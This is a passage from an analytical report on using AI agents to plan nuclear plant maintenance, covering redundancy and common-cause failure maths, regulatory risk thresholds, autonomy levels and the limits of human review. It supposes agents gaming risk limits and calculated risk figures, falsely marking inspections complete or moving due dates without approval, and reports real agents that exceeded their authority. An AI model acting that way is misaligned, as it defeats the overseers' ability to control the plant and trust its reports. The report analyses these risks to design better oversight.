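For two redundant pumps, the plant loses the function only when both have failed. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both have failed t hours after a test is about (λt)², and the average over the interval is (λT)²/3. Some failures have a shared cause, however. A common method, the beta-factor model, assigns a fixed fraction β of all failures to shared causes, and these failures disable both pumps at once. The mean unavailability of the pair is then approximately

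((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 5%, the two intervals compare as follows.

| Equipment | Test every 720 hours | Test every 2,160 hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump | 0.0036 | 0.0108 | 3 times |
| Two pumps, no common cause | 0.000017 | 0.00016 | 9 times |
| Two pumps, 5% common cause | 0.00020 | 0.00068 | 3.5 times |

A second pump greatly reduces unavailability, but at the 720-hour interval the 5% common-cause share makes the pair's unavailability about 11 times that of two fully independent pumps. Common causes account for 92% of the pair's unavailability at 720 hours and 79% at 2,160 hours. Lundteigen and Rausand similarly find that common causes contribute about 87% of the total for three sensors of which two must work, with a 10% common-cause share.

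How a maintenance agent plans work on the two pumps may therefore matter more than the test intervals it sets. If it plans identical work on both pumps and repeats its errors on both, β will rise. If β rose to 20% and tests still took place every 720 hours, the pair's unavailability would be 0.00073, slightly higher than if the interval alone were tripled. Nobody has measured how much an agent would change β, so the 20% is only an illustration.

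The timing of tests within the interval also matters. The formula assumes that staff test both pumps at the same time. If they alternate, testing one pump or the other every 360 hours, they find a shared fault in half the time, provided they check the second pump as soon as the first fails its test. The pair's unavailability falls from 0.00020 to about 0.00010 with the same number of tests. An agent that moved both tests to the same day to save a technician's trip would lose this benefit.

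These formulas also assume that the failure rate is constant, that every test finds every fault, and that each test or repair leaves the pump as good as new. The NRC handbook has a similar rule for real failures. It counts the pump as unavailable for half the period since it last worked, plus the repair time. If botched maintenance disables the pump on the day it returns to service, the fault lasts for the whole interval, and the half-interval rule understates the harm.

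The figures also leave out the time a test takes. If each test puts the pump out of action for four hours, its unavailability rises by 4/T. The totals become 0.0092 for the shorter interval and 0.0127 for the longer one, so the longer interval gives about 40% more unavailability instead of three times as much. If the pump can still respond during the test, the original comparison holds. An agent that chose intervals would need to know whether the pump can respond during each test procedure.

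The reactor risk from pump unavailability also depends on how often the plant needs the pumps. Assume that one sudden shutdown a year requires them, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that every other means of cooling fails too. With tests every 720 hours, this sequence contributes 1 × 0.00020 × 0.01, or 0.000002 per year, to core damage frequency. If a cut in turbine maintenance doubles the number of shutdowns while the test interval triples, the contribution rises about sevenfold, to 0.000014 per year. If one reviewer checks the turbine change and another checks the pump change, each might see only a modest change and miss the combined effect.

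### What do overlapping outages add?

Equipment is also unavailable while people work on it, and this can matter more than hidden failures. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect for a pair of safety devices, each with one hidden failure per million hours, a yearly test and a month-long repair. Hidden failures of both devices make the pair unavailable 0.00256% of the time. If workers isolate both devices whenever they repair one, repairs make the pair unavailable for another 0.146% of the time, about 57 times as much.

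For a nuclear plant, PRA can express the effect of an outage as added core damage probability:

added probability = rise in core damage frequency × duration

The table applies this to pump A and the diesel generator that would power pump B in a blackout. The frequencies are illustrative, not taken from a real plant. Core damage frequency is 0.00001 per year with nothing out of service. Each outage lasts 72 hours, or 72/8,760 of a year.

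| Out of service for 72 hours | Core damage frequency (per year) | Rise (per year) | Added core damage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.16 in a million |
| Diesel generator for pump B | 0.00004 | 0.00003 | 0.25 in a million |
| Both together | 0.0005 | 0.00049 | 4.0 in a million |

If schedulers do the two jobs in different weeks, the total is about 0.4 in a million. Doing them together raises it about tenfold, to about 4 in a million (0.00049 × 72/8,760), because a blackout during both outages would leave no standby pump with power. During either outage alone, one pump would still have power.

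NUMARC 93-01 has thresholds for judging such a figure. The NRC (2018) endorsed revision 4F of the guideline, and the NRC's *Regulations and Guidance* page listed that revision as current in 2023. The guideline applies the thresholds to each planned combination of out-of-service equipment:

- Below 0.000001, normal work controls are enough.
- From 0.000001 to 0.00001, the licensee should assess factors that it cannot quantify and take action to manage the risk.
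- Above 0.00001, the licensee should not normally enter the configuration by choice.

The thresholds for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby, are ten times lower. The guideline also recommends that operators think carefully before voluntarily entering any configuration with a core damage frequency above 0.001 per year, however short the work, and that they stay in it only very briefly.

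Each job on its own falls well within normal work controls. The overlap falls in the middle band, where the most basic remedy is to change the order of the work. An overlap of less than about 18 hours would stay below the lower threshold, and one lasting seven and a half days would cross the upper one. A plan that looks acceptable at first can therefore become unacceptable if a spare part arrives late. At many plants the technical specifications would restrict this overlap anyway, and conventional software could run the same calculation and block the plan.

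The thresholds are one acceptable method, and licensees may set others to suit their plant. An agent could stay below them and still add substantial risk over a year. If its only safety limit is to keep the added risk of each configuration below one in a million, it may learn to add work to each configuration until the risk is just under that limit. Fifty configurations a year at 0.9 in a million would add 45 in a million, more than four times the illustrative plant's annual baseline risk. NUMARC 93-01 aims to control this total as well as each temporary increase, but its advice to assess accumulated risk is for plants that routinely cross the thresholds, which this plant would never do. Limits on how long individual equipment may be out of service would prevent some of the excess.

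Pricing the risk instead of limiting it causes a different problem. Suppose that overlapping the two jobs saves $500,000 and that the developers value a core damage accident at $100 billion. The added accident probability then has an expected cost of about $360,000, which is less than the savings, so the agent would choose the overlap. Some economists might agree. But under the guideline, savings are not a reason to skip risk management, and an agent that trades safety against money at any fixed price does not have safety as its top priority.

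### What does PRA leave out?

PRA suits the two calculations above. An older IAEA report describes allowed outage times and test intervals as relatively simple to model. Maintenance quality is harder to represent, because analysts usually estimate the failure rate λ from experience under past maintenance. If an agent postpones overhauls and λ doubles, a PRA with the old value will show no change in risk. Analysts can update the value only after failures occur, which may take years.

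PRA models also tend to treat a pump as either working or failed. The NRC handbook separates complete failures from degraded performance and from early signs of trouble that have not yet affected the pump's function. Much of a maintenance agent's work would concern early signs such as Pump A's noisy bearing, for which the standard model has no direct input.

Analysts also can't add the agent's own mistakes to the model with any confidence. According to the three regulators, no method existed in 2024 for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. An analyst could guess how often an agent misranks a defect, but would also have to guess how often it makes the same mistake on both pump A and pump B. The methods are even less mature for mistakes that affect several reactors. The NRC handbook has only an interim approach to common-cause failures that affect more than one unit at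 a site.

The model also has gaps in the accidents it covers. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised plant risk studies for considering only damage to the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. NUMARC 93-01 calls for licensees to plan for a loss of pool cooling when they move fuel to the pool during an outage, but it relies on judgement and requires no core damage figure. For a reactor at power, the guideline's assessment covers equipment failures, internal floods and fires. It includes other hazards, such as severe weather, only when they are imminent or likely during the work. Many plants assess fire risk by judgement because their fire studies do not produce comparable numbers.

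Maintenance also changes the plant in small ways that are hard to model. Workers put up scaffolding, disconnect wires, prop fire doors open and remove flood barriers. Under the guideline, licensees should consider such changes. The NRC has separate guidance on accounting for PRA uncertainties in decisions, but applying either one depends on someone noticing what the model omits.

This matters more if an agent uses the calculated risk as its target, because it has no reason to avoid risks that the calculation leaves out. Many plants have a PRA for operation at power but assess shutdown work by judgement. An agent that minimised the PRA figure could move jobs from normal operation into the refuelling outage, which would lower the calculated risk but might raise the real risk. Some outage work requires staff to lower the water level in the reactor, and if cooling fails while the level is low,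 the water can boil away and uncover the fuel. NUMARC 93-01 notes that plants can do many jobs at lower overall risk while the reactor is running.

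## How do the risks change from human supervision to full autonomy?

A maintenance agent can misjudge the condition of a pump bearing whether or not anyone reviews its plan. Autonomy changes who can correct the mistake before it affects the plant, and how much time they have. Once a bad plan has taken effect, the level of autonomy matters less, because a fault in standby equipment can stay hidden for months with or without human supervision.

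### The NRC's five levels

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, also known as NUREG-2261, covers the fiscal years 2023 to 2027 and describes five "notional" levels of AI and autonomy:

- **Level 0:** The plant uses no AI.
- **Level 1, insight:** AI assists human decisions in ways that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control.
- **Level 2, collaboration:** Algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out.
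- **Level 3, operation:** Algorithms make decisions and act on them, with human oversight.
- **Level 4, fully autonomous:** The algorithm operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight.

The NRC expects that higher levels may need greater regulatory scrutiny. The levels are a planning aid and place no legal requirements on licensees.

The scale combines autonomy and consequences in a single rating. Software that reorders office chairs without human approval would fit none of the levels, because it is too independent for level 1 and too harmless for level 4. Combining the two also makes it easy to assign a tool to level 1 by mistake. A tool that only summarises pump A's repair history looks like level 1, but if a misleading summary leads the screening committee to postpone the repair, the tool has affected safety and belongs at level 2.

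Level 2 is human-supervised operation and level 4 is full autonomy, but level 3 could be either. If a supervisor has two days to stop each plan before it takes effect, a person still controls every decision. If the supervisor only reads a monthly summary of the agent's decisions, they take effect before anyone reviews them, which is full autonomy. A licensee that describes its agent as level 3 would need to say which it means.

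### Automation and autonomy

The reactor protection system in a nuclear plant already performs one of the plant's most urgent safety tasks without waiting for an operator. It shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as reactor pressure crosses a set limit. The NRC calls this automation because the system follows rules that people wrote in advance. In an autonomous system, an algorithm trained on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

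The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission define autonomy slightly differently, as the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated.

Software that issues a work order for pump A when vibration crosses a limit set by an engineer is automation. An agent that reads the pump's history and decides whether to inspect it, overhaul it or wait is autonomous. A model that learned the vibration limit from data but always issues the same work order falls somewhere between the two under the NRC's definition, because training determined only when it issues the order.

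An engineer can inspect the written rules of a reactor protection system, whereas tests of a trained model cover only the cases that someone thought to test. The protection system can also fall back on a safe action, shutting the reactor down. Maintenance planning has no equally simple fallback, because postponing work and ordering needless overhauls can both do harm.

### Four regions, and no numbers

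The three regulators' model has separate axes for the amount of autonomy and the significance of failure, which the NRC's levels mix. The two axes give four regions. The examples in the upper row below are the regulators', and those in the lower row are illustrations.

| | People make the decisions, with help from AI | AI makes the decisions, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3: tools that help to maintain safety systems | Region 4: AI-optimised control and protection |
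| Failure has minimal or no direct effect | Region 1: a tool that suggests when to service an office lift | Region 2: software that books the lift service itself |

A human-supervised agent that plans work on pump A belongs in region 3. The regulators say that the key difference between regions 3 and 4 is time. People can verify the output before anyone acts on it in region 3, but verification may be impossible within a reasonable time in region 4, so either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must limit the damage. Full autonomy would therefore seem to move the agent to region 4 only if it left people too little time to verify the plan.

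Algorithms that control a reactor may need to act within seconds, so requiring human approval could defeat their purpose. By contrast, if a fully autonomous maintenance agent decides in March to postpone a repair until December, people have plenty of time to check the decision, but the licensee has chosen not to have them do so. The argument for removing human approval from routine maintenance planning therefore has to rest mostly on saving labour.

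The regulators present the model as one way to think about risk and make no claim about how to quantify it. Risk is usually calculated from how bad a failure would be and how likely it is, but the model's axes have no units, and its second axis shows autonomy instead of likelihood. Autonomy affects whether people can intercept an error, but how often the agent makes errors depends on its training, its data and the task. The regulators could not add a failure probability because they knew of no method for calculating one for an AI component.

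Two agents in region 3 could therefore carry very different risks. A licensee can use the regions to decide how much evidence to gather, but an agent's region is not evidence that it is safe. The regulators also suggest considering whether a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. The pump A agent can both introduce faults and miss them, and people can only partly verify its output because nobody can measure today how worn the bearing will be in December.

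### Pump A at each level

The table applies the NRC's levels to the earlier mistake, in which an agent postpones pump A's bearing replacement for nine months. At levels 0 and 1, human planners make the same mistake. At level 3, the table assumes that the plan can be vetoed for two days. At level 4, the plant has an independent checker, conventional software that tests the agent's plan against fixed rules before it can take effect.

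| Level | Who decides | How long people can catch the error | Evidence needed | What remains if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Committee and planners | Days of review, then periodic tests | Staff qualifications and sound procedures | Not applicable |
| 1 | The same people; the agent only forecasts workshop hours | The same | That the output cannot influence the repair | The whole human process |
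| 2 | Committee, on the agent's recommendation | Days of review, then periodic tests | The agent's accuracy, and how often reviewers catch its mistakes | Committee, tests, pump B |
| 3 | The agent, unless a supervisor stops it | Two days, then periodic tests | As at level 2, plus proof that supervisors notice in time and can take over | Supervisor, tests, pump B |
| 4 | The agent | Periodic tests only | That the agent and its technical limits are safe enough without review | Independent checker, tests, pump B |

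Every level of autonomy includes periodic tests, but a pump with a worn bearing may pass them. Pump B is a weaker backup if the same agent plans its maintenance. The independent checker would catch a wrongly postponed repair only if someone had written a rule that covers it, such as a maximum postponement when vibration is rising.

### Does risk rise smoothly with autonomy?

If everything else stays the same, each step towards autonomy tends to add a little more risk. How much it adds depends on how well the people at that step were doing their job.

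Full autonomy multiplies the number of errors that take effect by 1/(1 − c), where c is the share that human reviewers would have caught. Suppose the agent wrongly postpones ten repairs of safety-related equipment a year. If reviewers catch eight of these errors, full autonomy raises the number that take effect from two to ten. If reviewers catch only one, the number rises from nine to ten. A small increase may therefore mean only that supervision was already weak.

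Differences between pieces of equipment can outweigh differences between levels. In the earlier example, with one shutdown a year that needs the pumps and a 1 in 100 chance that all other cooling fails, the loss of both pumps contributed 0.000002 per year to core damage frequency. If pump A's bearing is too worn to last through an accident, the plant depends on pump B, whose mean unavailability is 0.0036. The contribution becomes 1 × 0.0036 × 0.01, or 0.000036 per year. Over nine months, the additional core damage probability is

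(0.000036 − 0.000002) × 0.75 ≈ 25 in a million

For comparison, the US industry guideline advises licensees not to choose a plant configuration that adds more than 10 in a million. Here the screening committee approved the postponement, so humans supervised the agent throughout.

Suppose a fully autonomous agent plans maintenance for the river-water pumps outside the safety systems, and its mistake causes one extra shutdown. With the same figures, that shutdown adds 1 × 0.00020 × 0.01, or 2 in a million, to the risk, and staff learn about it immediately. The supervised agent's mistake is more than ten times as dangerous because it affects standby equipment and nobody sees it.

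These numbers are only illustrative. If the bearing becomes too worn halfway through the nine months, the added probability falls to about 13 in a million. A pump that runs for 12 hours before it seizes also removes heat when the reactor needs cooling most, and gives staff time to arrange another way to cool it. Both corrections apply regardless of who approved the plan.

Equipment failures can also leave little or no time for review. If pump B fails while mechanics have pump A open, the planner may have only hours to rearrange the work, and the senior reactor operator must judge immediately whether equipment can still do its job. An agent that could replan within minutes, unaffected by fatigue, might reduce risk here. But these situations are unusual, so a model trained on routine work is more likely to be wrong.

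The move to full autonomy may also be hard to reverse. If a plant has dismissed its planners, a supervisor who stops the agent's plan may have nobody who can write a better one. The three regulators suggest maintaining a minimum level of qualification among staff whose jobs AI augments. They also want developers to consider how people will know when to intervene, how control will pass to them and when it can return to the AI.

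### Who proposes to run reactors without people?

The main US proposal concerns microreactors, which are far smaller than the plants discussed so far. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), usually called Part 57, is a proposed rule for new reactors with simple designs and low potential radiological consequences. According to a summary on the NRC's *Proposed Part 57* page, applicants could include design features and programmes for remote or autonomous operation. The rule offers no route to full autonomy for today's large plants.

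NRC staff (2025) distinguish remote reactors from autonomous ones, though their definitions are not an official agency position. A remote reactor has human operators at another location. An autonomous reactor can run and perform its safety functions without an operator, even if it loses outside communication, and can compensate for failures without outside help.

Under Part 57, one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors, according to the trade magazine POWER. Devanney says in the opinion piece *Part 57* that a plant could in theory have no staff on site if the NRC approved it. He reads the proposal as allowing "operator independent" plants, where public safety doesn't rely on any operator action. The NRC text (2026) has a separate section on operator licences for "operator-dependent facilities", which is consistent with his reading.

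Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in early October 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC had just finalised a different rule and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under a presidential order to speed up licensing. There is also little experience behind the proposal. No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere in spring 2026, according to SEJ's *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*.

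Radiant, a US start-up, plans to run its one-megawatt Kaleidos microreactor for at least 150 hours without operator intervention, according to OKDiario's *A US startup will run its tiny nuclear reactor for 150 hours*. The run would be a useful test of the reactor's controls but would show little about maintenance, because 150 hours is just over six days and the standby pumps in the earlier examples are tested every 30 days.

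A project by NuCube Energy, another microreactor developer, comes closer to maintenance planning. In April 2026, the company announced that it would work with Argonne National Laboratory to test automated start-up, remote monitoring and predictive maintenance together in a simulation of its reactor. Predictive maintenance means forecasting when equipment will need attention. NuCube didn't say in the announcement whether software or a person would act on the forecast. The company expects "a drastic reduction in operational costs", so it has a commercial reason to keep staffing low.

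### Controlling a reactor is a different job

Most research on autonomous reactors concerns control, which means adjusting the reactor's power from moment to moment. In July 2026, a US team reported using AI to adjust the power of a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia worked with the reactor in real time. The team began with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The model calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod to keep the power steady, and nobody on site moved the rod by hand.

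The reactor's own safety systems could override the AI throughout. This is good practice, but a maintenance agent could not rely on the same arrangement. The protection system responds to conditions in the reactor, so it would not detect that a standby pump was overdue for an overhaul. A maintenance agent might also plan the upkeep of the safety systems themselves, and a bad plan could weaken the equipment meant to limit the consequences of other failures.

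The same laboratory leads Prometheus, which aims to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The US government selected it in July 2026 for $60 million over three years, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). However, POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports that the Department of Energy's wider programme is meant to use "human-in-the-loop" AI. That programme covers design, licensing, construction and operation, so people could remain involved in some stages while software controls the reactor in another. The terms "autonomous" and "human-in-the-loop" therefore don't specify who would approve a maintenance plan.

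Control is also easier to test. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose control-rod movements, then ran its choices in a reactor simulator, which showed the result of every run. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 synthetic examples, the share of runs that ended within 1% of the target power rose from 6% to 92%, with 2,000 runs for each size of training set.

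They warn that the model is not a safety solution by itself. The task had a single step, and the experiment did not cover abnormal operation or faulty sensors. A maintenance agent would face many steps and many faulty sensors, and the result of a postponed repair may take months to appear. A simulator could shorten the wait only if it correctly modelled bearing wear, mechanics' mistakes and the faults that tests miss. Success in reactor control is therefore weak evidence about maintenance planning.

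### Who would do the repairs?

At a large plant, people would still do the physical work under full autonomy. Mechanics would replace pump A's bearing, and operators would isolate and test the pump. None of the proposals above describes robots that could do this work. A microreactor without permanent staff would need visiting crews, or would have to be moved elsewhere for major work. Part 57 allows moving transportable reactors to a central refurbishment facility.

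Even when an agent plans maintenance with full autonomy, the people who carry out the work can catch some of its mistakes. A mechanic who opens pump A and finds a perfect bearing can report that the overhaul was unnecessary. An operator may refuse to isolate pump A because pump B is already out of service. But these checks apply only to work that the agent orders. If it postpones a repair, no mechanic visits the pump and nobody has a work order to question. Under full autonomy, people would therefore be more likely to catch harmful work than missing work.

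Cutting staff would weaken this protection further. Technicians on their rounds notice leaks, smells and strange noises, and the agent uses their condition reports to plan maintenance. With fewer people on rounds, the agent would depend more on installed sensors, which were chosen before anyone knew which faults would occur.

### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026, AI developers and outside investigators reported cases in which general-purpose agents had acted beyond what people had authorised. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one such case, in which hundreds of agents in a security test took part in an attack on another company's computers.

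Those agents had broad access to software tools and were working on hacking tasks, so the cases don't show how often a maintenance agent would exceed its authority. Nor are they evidence that such an agent would deliberately damage a plant. It would more plausibly take a shortcut to its goal, such as marking an overdue inspection as complete to clear the backlog.

The cases do show that an agent's level of autonomy depends on what its computer account allows, not just on whether the licensee has told it to wait for approval. Suppose the licensee classes the pump A agent as level 2 but gives it an account that can change due dates in the maintenance database. If the agent disregards its instructions and moves the bearing replacement to next year, the change takes effect without review. The screening committee may never see the change, because it received no recommendation.

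## Can human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

If the licensee has set the agent's permissions correctly, a qualified person must approve every plan. This protects the plant only if the reviewer notices when a plan is wrong, and most plans will be right. No known experiment has measured how many mistakes planners catch in a maintenance agent's schedule, so the evidence comes from nuclear control rooms, a diagnostic tool for plant pumps, and other fields such as medicine.

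### How review goes wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Stein discusses the review of nuclear safety documents, but both errors could also occur in maintenance planning. If the agent recommends a needless overhaul of pump A and the planner approves it even though the pump's last vibration reading was normal, the planner makes an error of commission. If the agent leaves the pump's bearing replacement out of the schedule and the planner doesn't notice, that is an error of omission.

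Omissions are probably harder for planners to catch, as they are for mechanics, because missing jobs don't appear on the approval screen. They are also harder to study. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an established measure of automation bias that counts the cases in which people abandon a correct judgement for the system's wrong one. If nobody thought of a missing job, there was no correct judgement to abandon, so the measure doesn't count the omission.

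Complacency is a decline in checking after a long run of good results. A planner might open the vibration trend for each of the first 20 schedules but read only the agent's summary by the 200th. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Even with unreliable automation, they detected fewer failures than people who did the task by hand.

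A planner who only approves schedules gets no practice in working out which jobs conflict and can gradually lose that skill. New planners may never learn it. Stein warns that an organisation can keep up its output while losing the ability to detect errors independently.

Some reviewers trust the agent too little. After one needless overhaul, a planner may redo every plan by hand or dismiss a correct warning about pump A. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect. Some distrust is justified, though. The same article cites evidence that an aid less than about 70 to 75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid.

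The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warn against trusting AI too much or too little. They point out that reactor operators usually notice a fault because they can memorise the logic behind their control panels and compare instruments. A maintenance planner can't check an agent in these ways if nobody can trace its reasoning.

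### What have nuclear experiments tested?

The NRC says it bases much of its human-factors guidance on research from fields such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount on nuclear experiments. The existing nuclear experiments mostly show that good advice helps. In 1991, operators at a simulator in Halden, Norway, diagnosed faults better with a rule-based program called DISKET, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. In another experiment, described in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), 32 graduate students made fewer wrong decisions and reported less mental workload when they used a system that identifies the right procedure for an abnormal event.

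Neither result concerns wrong advice, and a control-room operator may learn of a mistake much sooner than a maintenance planner.

The study closest to maintenance planning is *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* by Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024). Their tool, VIPER, diagnoses fouling in the river-water system at the Salem plant and its equivalent at neighbouring Hope Creek. Seven people with some experience of maintenance work or its software talked through the display while a researcher operated it. Most said they verified the diagnosis using a table of the measurements that had most influenced the model.

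The table is a weak check on the diagnosis because both come from the same model and sensors. If a temperature sensor is faulty, both will reflect the false reading. The study tested whether the display was easy to use, but not whether people could catch a wrong diagnosis.

Walker and colleagues also asked staff at a utility event which experiment to run next. Seven people chose a study of trust, and five chose a comparison of decisions made with and without the model's diagnosis. An earlier conference survey suggests that the comparison matters, because Idaho National Laboratory concluded from it that people would probably act on the tool's recommendation without understanding the algorithm, as long as the tool gave them enough information to trust it.

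### NuHF-Claw and the overloaded operator

A 2026 proposal would have software estimate how much mental load the human is under. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe an AI agent for digital control rooms that works in four steps:

- It diagnoses the event from reactor data and finds each step of the written procedure on the operator's screens.
- A simulated operator, built on a psychological model of memory and attention, predicts how long the steps will take and where a person may get confused.
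- A language model estimates the probability of human error in the current conditions.
- A "safety gate" combines the two estimates. If the risk is low, the agent may help with minor screen navigation. If it is high, the agent can only suggest actions, and a person must approve them.

The team tried this on a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, using a shutdown procedure. They describe recruiting three graduate students but mention six participants when discussing the results. The predicted times closely matched the recorded cursor movements, and the predicted workload agreed with the participants' questionnaires.

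These results support the model of the operator, but they don't show that the gate helps people reject wrong advice, because the reported experiment included no such test. The participants also marked off each step on a card, which eliminated errors of omission, the kind that matter most when a planner reviews a schedule.

Another difficulty with the design is that the gate requires human approval when the operator seems overloaded, which is when approval is least reliable. In maintenance planning, a workload estimate might be more useful for limiting how many plans one person approves before the week's schedule freezes.

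### What happens when the advice is wrong?

In *Bias in the Loop*, a study outside the nuclear industry, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong cell. When spotting an error required understanding the rules about which emissions count, they caught only 31%.

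A wrong date in a work order looks like a mistyped number. A reviewer is more likely to miss that a slow start means pump A has failed, because recognising this takes knowledge of the rules.

Workers also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to correct the number themselves. Rejecting an agent's schedule takes more work, because the planner has to find another week, available mechanics and a spare part. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, but workers who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors.

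The workers were not experts. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards their scores were wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch rare errors. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, and the workers may have missed some errors because the task was hard.

AI advice can mislead professionals too. Stein summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. A maintenance plan gets more scrutiny than these diagnoses did, since several people handle it and a later test may expose a mistake.

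Experts also appear to resist automation bias when a task is part of their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and three other studies with similar conditions found much weaker effects. This is encouraging for review by plant planners, who know the equipment and care about the result.

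But expertise may not protect every aspect of a reviewer's judgement. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), AI recommendations changed how much evidence people required before deciding, and experts were as susceptible as novices. Stein adds that people who oversee a tool well when it is new may not still do so after two years of use.

### From 330 errors to 66

One vendor's tools reportedly processed about 33,000 condition reports. Suppose an agent screens that many each year, roughly the output of two or three plants, and ranks 1% of them too low. That makes 330 errors. Reviewers who read every report and catch 80% of the errors find 264 and leave 66. In general,

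errors left = reports × agent's error rate × (1 − share caught)

At a 1% error rate, reviewers read 99 correct rankings for every wrong one. If that rarity lowers their attention, the result changes quickly.

| Agent's error rate | Errors a year | Share that reviewers catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 330 | 80% | 66 |
| 1% | 330 | 50% | 165 |
| 1% | 330 | 31% | 228 |
| 0.5% | 165 | 60% | 66 |
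| 0.2% | 66 | 0% | 66 |

The 31% is the catch rate that Beck and colleagues found for errors of understanding. The other rates are illustrative because nobody has measured how far planners' attention falls as an agent improves. The last row shows that an agent could become five times as accurate and leave the plant no safer if reviewers stopped checking its work. A licensee that still assumed an 80% catch rate would expect only 13 errors to remain.

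An average catch rate can also hide a low catch rate for the worst errors. Suppose 300 of the 330 errors are obvious and 30 are subtle, and reviewers catch 82% of the obvious ones and 31% of the subtle ones. They catch 77% overall, which is close to the original assumption. But they miss about 21 of the 30 subtle errors, so subtle errors go from 9% of all errors before review to 28% of those that remain.

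A random audit would catch few of the 66 remaining errors. If experts screen 5% of the reports again from scratch, they read 1,650 a year and find only about 3 of those errors, even if they miss nothing. If nobody had reviewed the reports before, the same audit would find 16 or 17 of the 330 errors.

An audit is more useful for measuring how well reviewers catch errors than for removing the errors they miss. If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, a year's audit would find about eight errors instead of three. A single month's audit would reveal much less, because it would find no errors about 76% of the time at the 80% catch rate and about 50% of the time at the 50% rate.

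### Review designs and what they cost

Stein recommends several ways to keep human review effective, and most of them fit maintenance planning. The table estimates the labour each would require for 33,000 reports a year, assuming that a full human judgement takes 15 minutes, the time Nuclearn assumes for manual screening.

| Design | Hours a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges every report before seeing the agent's answer | 8,250 | Removes most of the labour saving |
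| The same, for the 10% of reports with most safety significance | 825 | Misses errors in the other 90% |
| Random audit of 5% | about 410 | Finds few of the errors |
| 100 seeded errors | 25, plus preparation | Works only if the seeds resemble real mistakes |
| Four weeks a year without the agent | about 630 | Needs manual tools and enough trained staff |

Reviewers who reach their own judgment before seeing the agent's answer can't be swayed by it. Because this takes so much work, Stein would reserve it for conclusions that matter to safety. Some staff whom Walker and colleagues surveyed proposed a similar arrangement to build trust, in which users would reach their own conclusion before seeing the model's. If the conclusions matched for months, however, that trust could turn into complacency.

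Grading the review by safety significance can fail if the agent does the grading. If it wrongly ranks pump A's fault as trivial and the plant reviews only high-ranked reports, nobody will check that report. A licensee could avoid this by grading reports according to the equipment involved, using a list that engineers maintain separately. Such a list would still miss indirect effects, such as a neglected turbine that trips the reactor.

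Seeded errors are mistakes that the licensee plants to test whether reviewers notice them. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 71% and 87%, a far more precise estimate than a small audit could give. The seeded errors should include missing jobs as well as wrong ones, and someone must remove them all before the plan becomes the real schedule. Seeding may also keep reviewers alert, because they see errors more often.

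Practice without the agent preserves planning skills and prepares staff for days when the agent is unavailable. It works only if the plant keeps its older procedures and software usable.

Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while following a procedure gave less protection. Teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. A screening committee could have the same weakness, since each member may assume that someone else has checked the agent's ranking. Naming one person who answers for each approval would be a simple way to reduce that risk.

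Giving reviewers more information has had mixed results. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested a decision aid in a simplified ship-collision task. Participants performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the task the aid used, but not when they were shown its confidence beside each recommendation. A planner may therefore benefit more from knowing that the agent ignores operators' handwritten logs than from seeing "92% confident" next to a recommended postponement.

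### Training and handover

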